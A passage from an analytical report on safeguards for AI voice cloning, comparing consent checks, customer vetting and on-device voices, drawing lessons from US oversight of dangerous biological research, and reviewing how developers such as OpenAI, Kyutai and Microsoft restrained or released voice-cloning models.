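The complaint argues that a false safeguard can be worse than none, because it makes people think the company is preventing unauthorised copying. The complaint is a draft that presents only one side, and Speechify might dispute it. But anyone can repeat a simple test of whether a product checks its own script, so this part of the evidence is stronger than the legal argument built on it.

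In September, Speechify changed how other companies' software creates voice clones through its service. Previously, the software sent the speaker's name and email address as evidence of consent. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that the company now issues a single-use phrase that expires quickly. The speaker reads it aloud, and the software sends the recording along with the sample to be cloned. Speechify refuses to make the clone if the words don't match the phrase or the voice doesn't match the sample.

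The company switched off the old method on 23 September without its usual twelve months' notice, explaining that "cloning a voice without checking the speaker agreed is a safety liability". It did so about eight weeks after the complaint, though the complaint may not have been the cause. The guide is for software developers and doesn't mention Studio, the product the federation tested. Existing clones kept working, so anyone who had copied a voice without permission could keep using it. If our team adds a check later, it should ask the owners of existing clones to pass it too.

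Speechify keeps the recording as evidence of consent. That helps settle disputes, but it also creates a collection of named people's voices that thieves would want.

#### People who can't pass

Speechify's method allows the voice sample and the consent recording to come from different years, which should help someone like Barry, the director who cloned his voice from a recording made before his illness. But the system might mishear his slurred speech and also fail to match it to the old recording. In its guide, Speechify tells people who misread the consent phrase to read it again, but that would do little for Barry, who can't speak clearly.

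Developers commonly compare two voices by using a speaker encoder to turn each into a list of numbers, then set a threshold for how similar the lists must be to count as a match. A strict threshold rejects more honest people who have a cold, a bad microphone or a disease, while a loose one accepts more impostors. The team should measure errors separately for patients, because most of them could fail even if the overall pass rate is 98%.

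The team should also measure separately how well the check stops casual users and professional fraudsters. In the earlier example, the full version added 40 units of harm from casual users and 20 from professionals. Suppose the check stops 38 of the 40 but only 10 of the 20. It then lets through 12 of the 60 units, so h is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the narrower version is worth +24 instead of +30. The team would still be right to build it, but testing only on casual users would have made the check look much better than it was.

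### Vetting customers and limiting what clones say

Vetting means finding out who a customer is before letting them clone a voice. A developer can ask for a payment card, an identity document or a description of the planned use, and have staff approve each customer. Consumer Reports recommended collecting card details and verifying customers' identities. It also suggested that companies consider supervised cloning, in which their staff take part, instead of a do-it-yourself product.

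These checks deter people who would misuse the tool only if they could stay anonymous, and they help investigators after misuse occurs. But they identify only the customer, not the person whose voice is uploaded. A man can give his real name and a valid card and still copy his former wife's voice without her consent. Approved customers can also share their accounts or have them stolen. Honest customers give up privacy and time, and people without the right documents may not get access at all. Three weeks of paperwork can be a serious setback for someone who is losing his speech.

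Vetting works better when the customer can vouch for the speaker. A speech clinic can confirm that its patient is the speaker on an old tape, which a live check may not be able to do. Suppose, as before, that patients with only old recordings account for half the benefit the release adds. If they all fail the live check, the narrower version is worth +14. If clinics reach 60% of them without adding harm, its value rises to +26.

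The team can also block certain voices or texts. ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. This protects presidents and singers, but not most private people, such as a grandson whose voice a scammer might imitate. It also blocks some satire that a politician could reasonably have accepted.

A text filter looks for scripts that resemble fraud. The federation tested Speechify with scripts based on known scams, such as a fake delivery fee, a boss asking for gift cards and a grandchild needing bail. Studio read them aloud without a warning. A filter should catch such obvious cases, but it can't distinguish a scammer's script from a novelist's scene about a scam. It also misses sentences that are harmful only in context. "It's me, please call this number" could be part of a fraud or a message to a friend.

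Screening, blocked voices and text filters all depend on the developer running the system. If the team publishes its weights with the encoder, it can ask users to follow the same rules but can't enforce them.

### Keeping a voice on its owner's device

A patient who wants to speak to his family in his own voice doesn't need a public voice-cloning service. Apple's Personal Voice, launched in 2023, copies the user's voice on their own iPhone, iPad or Mac. At first, users had to read 150 phrases aloud, which took about 15 minutes, and the device built the voice overnight. They could then type a sentence and have the device say it in person or on a call. In 2025 Apple reduced the recording to ten phrases and less than a minute of speech.

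Shorter recordings are easier for people who tire when they speak, but they would ordinarily also help someone copy a stranger's voice from a brief clip. Apple's system requires users to read phrases it chooses, so a clip of a stranger saying something else is still the wrong input. Developers can therefore make recording easier for patients without accepting whatever audio somebody happens to have.

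By default, the recordings and the finished voice stay on the device, though users can choose to sync the voice to their other Apple devices. Other apps have to ask permission to use it. Because the voice is stored locally, a leak at a speech company can't expose everybody's voice at once, and the patient can speak without an internet connection. Clinicians who clone voices offline on their own workstations get similar protection.

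Personal Voice is for people who still have a voice to record, so it wouldn't have helped Barry, who had only an old recording. Users also need a compatible Apple device, and they aren't allowed to use the voice commercially, which rules out the audiobook narrator. Someone who steals an unlocked phone, or persuades its owner to give a malicious app access to the voice, may still be able to misuse it.

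Microsoft planned a similar tool for Windows, Speak for Me, and reportedly cancelled it over security flaws. OffSeq's *Microsoft's Voice Clone Becomes Scary & Unsalvageable* warns that if AI agents and video-calling apps such as Microsoft Teams could use the cloned voice, an attacker might be able to speak as the user on a call. It doesn't report that this has happened to anyone.

In both products the speaker would normally have agreed to have their voice copied, so a consent check would not have reduced this danger, which comes from whoever can use the finished voice. Apple reduces it by having the owner approve each app, though that depends on people reading the request before they tap "allow". A developer building such a tool also has to assume that other software on the computer may be malicious.

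If the reports are right, Microsoft's decision protected people from a flawed product but left some patients without a tool they might have used. A version that worked only in face-to-face conversation, and that other programs couldn't access, would have been narrower still. It isn't clear whether Microsoft could have built it securely.

### Comparing the safeguards

Our team could combine several of these measures by giving everyone preset voices, offering hosted cloning to people who pass a live check, and letting clinics handle old recordings. If we also published weights, we could leave out the encoder, but we should expect someone to build a replacement eventually.

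| Safeguard | Legitimate uses kept | Misuse stopped | Does it survive release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving material out of training | Most, except work that needs the missing material | Misuse by people who can't retrain the model | Partly, since further training can restore the ability |
| Preset voices only, with no cloning ability | Uses that don't need a particular person's voice | Most copying of particular people | Partly, since outsiders can add cloning |
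| Withheld encoder | The same, plus cloning through a hosted service | Cloning by ordinary users of the download | Partly, until someone shares a workaround |
| Tick-box | All | Almost none | No |
| Recorded phrase matched to the voice | Uses by willing speakers who can still speak clearly | Most casual copying, and some professional fraud | No, since users can remove the check |
| Vetting customers | Uses by customers who apply and are approved | Much anonymous misuse | No |
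| Blocked voices and text filters | Most, except some satire and fiction | Copies of listed people, and obvious scam scripts | No |
| Voice kept on its owner's device | Everyday speech for people who record in time | Copying strangers from clips, and mass theft of voices | No, if people can run the model outside the device's controls |

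## Lessons from the review of dangerous biological research

Biologists have long argued about proposals with a few good uses and very large possible harms. Some biologists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous in order to learn how to fight them. This is a kind of dual-use research, which is meant to do good but produces results that someone could also use to cause serious harm. An accident in a single laboratory could start a pandemic. American officials and scientists have spent more than twenty years working out which of these experiments to allow, and their record can help a team reviewing an AI feature.

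### Seven experiments of concern

Much of the American system goes back to the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It listed seven kinds of experiment that should need approval. These would show how to make a vaccine useless, or would make a microbe more harmful, more contagious, resistant to drugs, able to infect new species, harder to detect or easier to use as a weapon.

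The list names results rather than particular microbes, so a researcher can compare it with a plan on paper, and it still applies when somebody discovers a new virus. The speech team's questions at the proposal stage work the same way. For example, the answer to "Does the feature imitate a particular real person?" doesn't depend on which model the engineers use.

Fink's committee proposed leaving the decision to the local safety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at about 400 American institutions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, it also proposed a national board of experts and wanted scientists to keep governing their own publications. The government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The committee doubted that rules for American researchers alone would achieve much, so it also called for an international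 forum. The National Research Council thought it better for scientists and officials to keep each other informed about possible problems than to ban whole areas of research.

### The bird flu papers

The board's best-known case reached it only after the researchers had finished their experiments and sent their papers to journals. In autumn 2011 it read two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of humans.

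Until then, nobody had known whether H5N1 could spread this way among mammals, so the results mattered to anyone preparing for a pandemic. They could also help someone make a dangerous virus. In December the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out details that would make misuse easier.

At the end of March 2012, the NSABB reversed itself. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that the World Health Organization had by then advised publishing both papers in full. The scientists had also revised their papers and shown the board unpublished data. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after some corrections.

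The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't immediately help anyone do harm and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also worried that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States held some back. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would immediately help someone do harm, and that flu-tracking systems weren't good enough to make much use of it. The US government sided with the majority in April, according to The Scientist.

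NSABB changed its mind in four months, but it had received new evidence, and ignoring that evidence would have been worse. Its main difficulty was that the altered viruses already existed, so nothing it said about the papers could reduce the chance of an accident in the two laboratories. It also had only crude options, because nobody had set up a way to give health officials any details left out of the papers without giving them to everyone. NSABB said scientists should deal with such problems early, rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication.

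Journals are generally a weak last check. In a 2012 survey of 127 life science journals, none reported ever refusing a paper on security grounds (cited in Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, 2017).

A company that doesn't review voice cloning until launch is in much the same position as the board. The trained model is already on its servers, where someone could steal it, and the reviewers can only decide who else gets to use it.

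### What the Gryphon study could measure

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. During the pause, the National Institutes of Health hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of the work. The method followed the *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* (2015) from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

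In *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2015) told the board that his firm would study accidents, security threats and benefits separately because each needed a different kind of evidence. For accidents, the firm would estimate the likelihood of each event that could lead to an outbreak and how bad the outbreak would be. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the debate, the board also wanted to know whether the research might spread to laboratories with weaker safety standards.

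NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, and Gryphon couldn't provide it. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents*, explain that human error dominated the risk and that hardly anyone had measured how often it occurred. In one scenario, a person was about thirty times more likely to respond wrongly to an exhaust fan's failure alarm than the fan was to fail. They found only one set of human error measurements from biology laboratories, and otherwise borrowed figures from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents and near misses, and apparently no count of its high-security laboratories.

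Gryphon reported relative risks. It could say that one kind of experiment was riskier than another, but not how likely either was to cause an outbreak. Suppose experiment A is ten times as risky as experiment B. Most people would accept both if B had a one in a billion chance of starting a pandemic, and refuse both if that chance were one in a thousand, though A is ten times as risky in either case. Ritterson and Casagrande say that the lack of absolute numbers left people arguing about how much risk is acceptable.

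The speech team will have a similar problem. By testing its live check, the team will learn whether the narrower version is safer than the full one, but not how much fraud either would add. Its data for estimating that may be even worse than Gryphon's.

The benefits were even harder to quantify, and Gryphon described them only in words. As Farquhar and colleagues explain, an analyst can list the steps by which an accident becomes a pandemic and put a rough number on each, but nobody can list the discoveries an experiment might lead to, since scientists do the experiment partly to find out. When researchers rebuilt the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic, critics complained that the promised benefits were vague. The researchers later said the work had helped manage the 2009 flu pandemic.

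The benefits of voice cloning are easier to assess than those of dangerous biological research, because the main ones are already known. The team can ask a speech clinic how many patients want their old voices back and what they use now, so a proposer who promises only that "people will find creative uses" is choosing to be vague.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest requiring scientists to include a project's expected damage in its cost, as estimated by an insurer or a government body. A one in ten thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage would add $1 million a year. Funders would then compare the project with others as usual, without putting a number on its benefits. The charge would also give laboratories a reason to become safer. But it could discourage them from reporting accidents if reports raise their premiums, and no insurer could pay for a pandemic. Speech companies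 would be hard to charge this way, because victims of voice fraud seldom know whose software the caller used.

Disagreements about values can also affect estimates of risk. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* points out that people who already support or oppose an experiment may misjudge its risks in line with that view, which makes facts and values hard to separate.

Outsiders had little time to check Gryphon's work. Klotz (2015) says in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* that he had less than a month to comment on the thousand-page report, so he looked only at the chapter on accidents. A speech company would probably write far less about an upload button, but it should still give critics enough time to read what it writes.

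### The 2017 rules

The pause ended in 2017, when the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a new review procedure, usually called P3CO, for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2017) covered pathogens that were likely to be very contagious and very harmful to people and that someone had made more contagious or harmful. It excluded surveillance, such as collecting virus samples from nature, and routine work on producing vaccines.

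A funding agency such as NIH first had ordinary scientific reviewers judge a proposal. If the work seemed likely to involve such a pathogen, the agency referred it to a group at HHS that was meant to include experts in safety, security, law and ethics as well as science. The group made a recommendation, and the agency decided whether to fund the project. A project had to meet all eight of these criteria, and a speech team can adapt most of them.

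| What the 2017 framework required | What the speech team could ask |
|---|---|
| Independent experts find the research scientifically sound | Has someone outside the team checked that the feature works? |
| The pathogen is a credible source of a future pandemic | Do people really have the problem that the feature is meant to solve? |
| The benefits to society justify the risks | Does the release do more good than harm? |
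| No feasible and equally effective method carries less risk | Would preset voices or a live check do? |
| The researchers can work safely and respond quickly to accidents | Who shuts down abuse at three in the morning? |
| They will communicate the results responsibly | Will we publish the weights, and what happens if we do? |
| The type of funding allows continuing oversight | Can anyone still control the feature after launch? |
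| The research is ethically justifiable | Could the people whom users copy reasonably accept it? |

The fourth criterion is the most useful, because it makes the scientist look for alternatives. The framework requires that there be "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question". A scientist may believe that an experiment's benefits outweigh its risks and still have to give it up because a safer method would answer the same question equally well.

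One weak point of the criterion is that whoever frames the question can determine the answer. "Can this virus learn to spread between mammals?" may be hard to answer without trying it, while several safer methods may help answer "Which vaccines should we stockpile?" A salesperson could do the same by asking how to let users clone any voice from any recording, since only unrestricted cloning would do that. The team should frame its question around what a person needs, such as a patient's wish for his family to hear his own voice.

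The word "equally" in the fourth criterion also makes the test for alternatives too strict. The live check in the imaginary calculation kept only 90% of the benefit, so it wouldn't count as an equally effective alternative, and the full upload button would pass the criterion. The button would still have to pass the third criterion, on risks and benefits. But a developer should prefer the safer feature whenever it does the job nearly as well, and record who loses out.

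### Four projects

ASPR, the part of HHS that handles preparedness, published the results in *Research Reviews*. The group reviewed four projects in total while the framework was active. It accepted two flu projects, with changes, after finding that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well. Scientific reviewers had approved both in 2013, but the 2014 pause stopped the risky parts, and funding for those parts wasn't released until 2019. The group refused the risky parts of the other two projects. One continued without them, and the other, from 2024, received no funding.

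The group therefore used the whole range of choices, including a narrower version of a project. But four projects is a very small number, and people disagree about what it means. Few scientists may have wanted to do this kind of research, or the agencies, which decided what to refer, may have let other risky projects through. The total can't settle this because it leaves out projects that an agency looked at and chose not to refer.

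Critics who wanted tighter control thought the definition was too narrow, and in 2023 NSABB recommended widening it. The critics also complained of secrecy, since the government doesn't publish the proposals it refuses. Many virologists worried more that wider rules would delay ordinary work on flu and vaccines, and that the paperwork would put an end to safe projects.

### From review to prohibition

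The Biden administration tried to satisfy both groups. Its policy of May 2024 would have covered more experiments than the old rules but fewer than a proposal of the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's rules, gave it an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in the New York Times. He found it much clearer but was disappointed that the public would still learn little about the research under review. Scientists who worried that rules would hold up useful research were mostly optimistic too. University staff, who had to apply the policy, were less happy because its wording was ambiguous and it lacked practical detail.

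The policy never took effect as planned. On 5 May 2025, a day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work. Lipsitch cautiously supported tighter rules, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts found the order vague and much too broad.

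Agencies paused 40 projects under the suspension in 2025, and about half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so critics doubt that these projects could have started a pandemic. A company can easily make the same mistake of stopping low-risk work. If its chief executive halts "dangerous voice features" without defining them, a cautious manager may stop work on audiobooks.

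The replacement policy took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research with seven kinds of result. The 2017 framework listed the same seven in nearly the same words, but under it reviewers were to take "extra care" with them. The 2026 policy also applies to any harmful biological agent, not just those that might start a pandemic. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

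The ban applies only if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and the policy gives examples as different as a surge in hospital admissions and a loss of farm trade. The policy's opening says some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote says people should weigh the harm against the benefit of developing medical treatments. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether an experiment is allowed.

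Scientists must first judge their own proposals and confirm the result in writing. If a project might fall under the ban, a committee at their institution helps them assess it and plan how to avoid the forbidden results. A single independent national body then advises the funding agency, within 90 days if possible. It mainly checks that the project doesn't fall under the ban, so it will weigh risks against benefits less than the 2017 group did. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

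Much of this is still unfinished. A federally funded research centre will run the national body, but ASPR says only that details will follow. The policy sets two different deadlines for agencies to issue guidance, 120 days (mid-November) in one place and 180 days in another. The suspension continues until the guidance and the review body are both in place. NIH has also proposed safety rules for all biohazards to replace guidelines that are almost fifty years old, and took comments until 19 October (NIH, 2026).

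The new policy has critics on both sides, and this time some of them agree. Lipsitch said its effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to discourage research into infectious diseases. The ASM, microbiologists' main professional society, says the banned categories are so broad that the country will be less able to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). One of its officers told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

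Better laboratories would make accidents rarer, and in many cases this may be enough. But Gryphon found that people cause most of the risk, so some risk remains even in a very good laboratory. If an accident could kill millions, and researchers could learn nearly as much from a safer experiment, it makes more sense to do the safer one.

### Mirror bacteria

In a footnote, the 2026 policy also bans funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which don't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

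In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror cell unless strong evidence shows that it would be safe. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages. The group included some of the people most likely to have created one. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had received funding to work towards a mirror cell, and she gave up that goal.

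The scientists reasoned that because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, people, animals and plants might fail to notice a mirror bacterium or to fight it properly. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria would probably have trouble with it too. If it could grow outside the laboratory, it might therefore infect many species and spread with little to stop it, and nobody could undo this. Built-in safeguards might fail, or somebody might remove them. Every step of this argument is uncertain, because nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. The scientists thought the possible damage was too large for this uncertainty to be reassuring.

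The group applied something like the no-safer-method rule and found that creating a mirror bacterium would have small benefits. Mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium could produce them cheaply, but chemists can already make many of them without any living organism. The group therefore opposed creating the bacterium but wanted work on the molecules to continue.

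Some scientists objected that the danger was too speculative to justify banning an organism that was at least a decade away and might grow too poorly to survive outside the lab. They also feared that restrictions would spread to harmless and useful chemistry. The first objection is fair as a point about probabilities, but the long wait seems more like a reason to decide early, because nobody had a product to sell or a hospital that depended on the organism, and most of the careers that a ban would damage hadn't started.

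The fear that limits would block useful chemistry has been harder to settle. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September, and much of their argument was about how far short of a mirror organism researchers should stop. Some components that a mirror cell would need could also make drugs much cheaper to produce. Allowing researchers to build every component would leave only a short step to the cell itself, but banning all of them would deprive patients of treatments. A speech company faces a smaller version of this problem if it keeps an encoder to make its own preset voices.

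In 2025, a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. An American funding ban followed in July 2026, but no government had yet passed a law against creating mirror cells, and scientists remained divided over the ban, according to 虎嗅网.

So far, scientists have given up very little by holding back. Nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by now even without the warning, so the fact that none exists doesn't show that the warning worked. The real test will come if making one becomes cheap enough for a single laboratory that disagrees with the warning. But the scientists did make the decision before anyone had much to lose by it, and they understood the work well enough to know which alternatives would serve the same purposes.

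### What a developer can copy

The no-safer-method rule puts the burden of proof on the person proposing the dangerous work, who has to explain why something safer won't do. The rule works for a software feature with almost no changes. The speech team's proposer should have to say, for each use on the list, what goes wrong with a preset voice and with a live check. Reviewers shouldn't have to find the alternatives themselves, because they usually know less about the system than the proposer does.

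Review before the work starts also transfers well to AI development, and the natural time for it is before anyone gathers recordings or trains an encoder. But one early review isn't enough, because experiments can have surprising results. Under the 2026 policy, scientists must stop immediately if their work may have become dangerous in one of the seven ways, and report it within 24 hours. AI models can also behave in ways their developers didn't expect. Suppose the team trains a model to offer only preset voices, and an engineer discovers that it will copy any voice if a user supplies a recording in the right format. She should be able to halt the release that day, without first proving that anyone would misuse the model.

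Outside reviewers are useful in biology for the same reasons as in a company. The 2026 policy requires the national body to provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. But outsiders depend on insiders for facts. NSABB changed its advice on bird flu partly because the scientists gave it information in March that it hadn't had in December. A developer should therefore give its reviewers the test results and failed attempts along with the argument for building the capability.

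The 2026 policy lets the national body check up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers said needed no review. This addresses the main doubt about the 2017 system, which relied on agencies to refer the right projects. This less obvious idea may be the policy's best one for a small company. If the speech team's engineers mark 40 changes in a year as harmless, an outsider could pick ten at random and read them. Ten is few enough to check properly, and engineers who know that someone may look will probably fill in the form more carefully.

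### What doesn't carry over

American reviewers have mostly controlled research through funding. The 2017 group did not need to forbid anything, because a project that lost its grant usually stopped. A speech company has no grant for a panel to cut off. Its money comes from customers and investors, and the customers who want the upload button are often the ones paying.

Even in biology, this method reaches only those who want government money. The 2026 policy merely encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar rules, with a warning that they may have trouble getting federal money later. It also leaves purely computational research mostly alone, including models that design biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list. This research is the part of biology most like AI development, and the ban restricts it least. To stop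 a piece of commercial software, a government generally has to pass a law about the product itself, as the EU did with nudifiers.

Copying is also much harder in biology. Someone who reads a paper about an altered virus still needs a laboratory, materials and people with years of training. A mirror bacterium would take many specialists and a great deal of money. If the few groups able to do such work refuse, it may not happen for years. Each refusal therefore prevents most of the harm, and r in the earlier calculation, the share of the harm that would happen anyway, is close to zero. For a voice model, which anyone can copy in minutes, r is already high.

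A slow review is therefore a bigger problem in software than in biology. The two flu projects waited about five years, and the reviewers still thought they were worth doing. Cloned voices were much worse five years ago than they are now, and a team that took that long to decide would find that its competitors had already released the product for free. The new national body's target of ninety days is closer to what a company could use.

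The speech team has one advantage over the biologists because it can run a small trial and then stop. It can let three clinics use voice cloning on its own servers for six months, count the complaints, and switch the service off if they are serious. Nobody can recall a contagious virus after releasing it. The team can therefore begin with less certainty than a pathogen laboratory needs, as long as it hasn't published the weights.

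## Whether restraint has held in voice cloning

Several developers have had to decide what to do with voice cloning after a trial ended. Their restraint could have held in any of three senses: the developer kept to its decision to hold back, others still didn't offer the capability, or people suffered less harm than a release would have caused.

The second sense needs little discussion, because anyone can already download a cloning model. The other two vary from case to case.

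### Shown but not released

At an annual event in November 2016, Adobe demonstrated VoCo, an experimental program that let an editor type words a person had never said and hear them in that person's voice. It needed about 20 minutes of the person's recorded speech. Adobe never sold VoCo, but many experiments it shows at the event never become products, so we can't tell whether fear of misuse was a major reason.

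In June 2023 Meta published a paper and sound samples for Voicebox, which could match a voice from two seconds of audio, but withheld the model and the code, citing the risk of misuse.

Microsoft's VALL-E 2 got the most attention. OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* collects press reports from July 2024, many with headlines calling the system too dangerous to release. Microsoft described it more mildly, as purely a research project that it had no plans to put in a product, and mentioned impersonation as a risk. The company had been selling voice copying to approved customers since 2021, so it withheld only this model while still offering the capability. Its cloud service requires the speaker to record a statement naming themselves and the company that will use the voice.

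As far as outsiders can tell, all three companies kept to their decisions. This was probably easy, because no customer had come to depend on the systems and a research group gets much of what it wants from a paper and a few impressive samples. Their restraint did little to keep the capability scarce. Less than two years after Adobe's demonstration, Google's researchers published a method that needed five seconds of speech instead of 20 minutes.

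### OpenAI's long preview

In late 2022, OpenAI built Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. OpenAI first used it in its own products, giving ChatGPT a voice in September 2023 and offering developers six preset voices that November, all made from samples recorded by professional actors. Customers couldn't make new voices.

Late in 2023 the company began letting a few partners create voices, and it described the results in OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). It gave five examples:

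| Partner | What it did with Voice Engine | Does this need a particular person's voice? |
|---|---|---|
| Age of Learning | Read aloud to children in a wider range of voices | No |
| HeyGen | Translated videos while keeping the speaker's own voice | Yes |
| Dimagi | Gave health workers spoken feedback in their own languages | No |
| Livox | Gave people who can't speak a voice that isn't robotic | Usually not |
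| Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute | Restored the voices of patients | Yes |

The last column gives the results of the test from the list of uses. Three of the five partners mostly needed a greater variety of good voices. The neuroscience institute had by far the strongest case for cloning. Its doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour, using a video she had recorded for a school project.

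OpenAI required its partners to get each speaker's explicit consent and to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. It barred partners from building tools that let individual users create their own voices. It also said that any wide release should come with a check that the speaker is knowingly adding their voice and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

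By December 2025 the company was selling the feature as Custom Voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access and presented the feature as a way for organisations to speak to customers in a "unique brand voice". The company limited Custom Voices to "eligible customers", who had to go through the sales team, and gave safety as the reason.

That limit was still in place in late October 2026. An approved organisation can make up to 20 voices from recordings. For each speaker, OpenAI asks for a sample of up to 60 seconds and a separate recording of a set consent sentence, and it rejects the request if the two voices don't match. OpenAI describes this check in its developer guide but doesn't mention a no-go list there. Any API customer, approved or not, can create a voice from a written description, but these voices currently work only with the company's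 live conversation model.

In the first sense, OpenAI's restraint has mostly held. It promised only to preview voice cloning and decide later whether to release it widely, and nearly four years after building the model, it still doesn't offer cloning to everyone. It also sensibly distinguishes invented voices, which most customers can use, from copies of real people.

But the restricted version now suits companies that want a brand voice better than it suits patients. The young woman from the pilot had lost her fluent speech, so she might well fail a check that rejects any departure from the script. The limit of 20 voices is ample for a company with three brand voices, but a speech clinic would reach it with its twentieth patient. OpenAI may make exceptions, but its guide doesn't define an eligible customer, so a clinic would have to ask the sales team. A brand can also usually get a distinctive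 voice without cloning. A developer that restricts access should check periodically whether the people who get it are the ones it meant to serve.

### Kyutai's change of mind

Kyutai's July 2025 model imitates a voice from a ten-second sample, but the laboratory withheld the encoder to make sure that people's voices "are only cloned consensually". It invited people to donate their own voices to add to its ready-made ones.

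Withholding the encoder probably mattered more in French than in English. Kyutai ran its own test using 15 news articles in each language. In French, its model scored 78.7 for likeness to the speaker, while the better of two ElevenLabs models scored 63.8. In English, its model scored 77.1, and a model from another developer scored 82.5. A French-speaking fraudster may therefore have had to settle for a worse copy, while an English-speaking one already had a model at least as good as Kyutai's, although the test compared only a few models.

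On 13 January 2026, the laboratory Kyutai released Pocket TTS, a voice-cloning model small enough to run faster than real time on two processor cores of an ordinary laptop. Kyutai added five more languages in April, including French. A copy of the download page from January shows that Kyutai asked users to log in and accept its ban on cloning without consent before downloading the model.

In the guide that accompanies Pocket TTS, Kyutai doesn't explain why it changed its mind, but it lists projects that other people have built with the model. One lets players of the game *Hogwarts Legacy* talk to its characters in the original actors' voices, and the entry doesn't mention whether the actors agreed. The project may be harmless, but it is the sort of use Kyutai had tried to prevent six months earlier.

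The new release also has benefits. eWeek's *Meet Pocket TTS* gives the example of someone with ALS who saves their voice on their own laptop before it deteriorates, without sending recordings to a company. Kyutai put a communication assistant for people with ALS online in February 2026. Kyutai could have served many of these patients with a version that required a live recording, as Apple does, though users could have removed the requirement.

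Kyutai still withholds the encoder for its 2025 model and asks for donated voices. Its restraint has held for that older model but not for voice cloning in general, which is what most people would care about. In its 2025 announcement, Kyutai did not warn any patient who donated a voice, or any customer who trusted it because of its policy, that the policy might last only half a year.

### Eleven days of VibeVoice

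Microsoft published VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. The model can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, and it copies voices from short recordings. On 5 September, the VibeVoice repository carried a notice that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". The notice didn't describe the misuse or its extent.

Microsoft first wrote that it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer can meet that condition for software that runs on other people's computers. The company later reworded the notice to say only that it had removed the text-to-speech code, with no condition for restoring it. The new wording is more honest about what Microsoft could achieve, but it gives outsiders no commitment to check.

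The withdrawal was only partial. By May 2026 Microsoft had restored the repository for its other speech models and marked the original model's public demonstration as disabled. But the repository page still linked to the original model's weights, which Microsoft was still hosting that August on its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page, and copies had also circulated.

Microsoft was more careful with its next speech model, a smaller one published in December 2025. According to the model card for *VibeVoice*, the company removed the part that users would need to create new voices and built in an audible notice that the speech is AI-generated. Two weeks later it added more preset voices, including some in nine languages other than English. This gave users who only wanted variety more voices to choose from without restoring cloning.

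The original withdrawal is hard to count as successful restraint in any of the three senses, because Microsoft removed the code but not the weights, and other people had copies of both. The withdrawal may have prevented some casual misuse by making the model harder to run. Its main benefit was probably to the December model, and Microsoft could have had that benefit in August if reviewers had asked whether a podcast generator needed to accept strangers' voices.

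### A voice from a photograph

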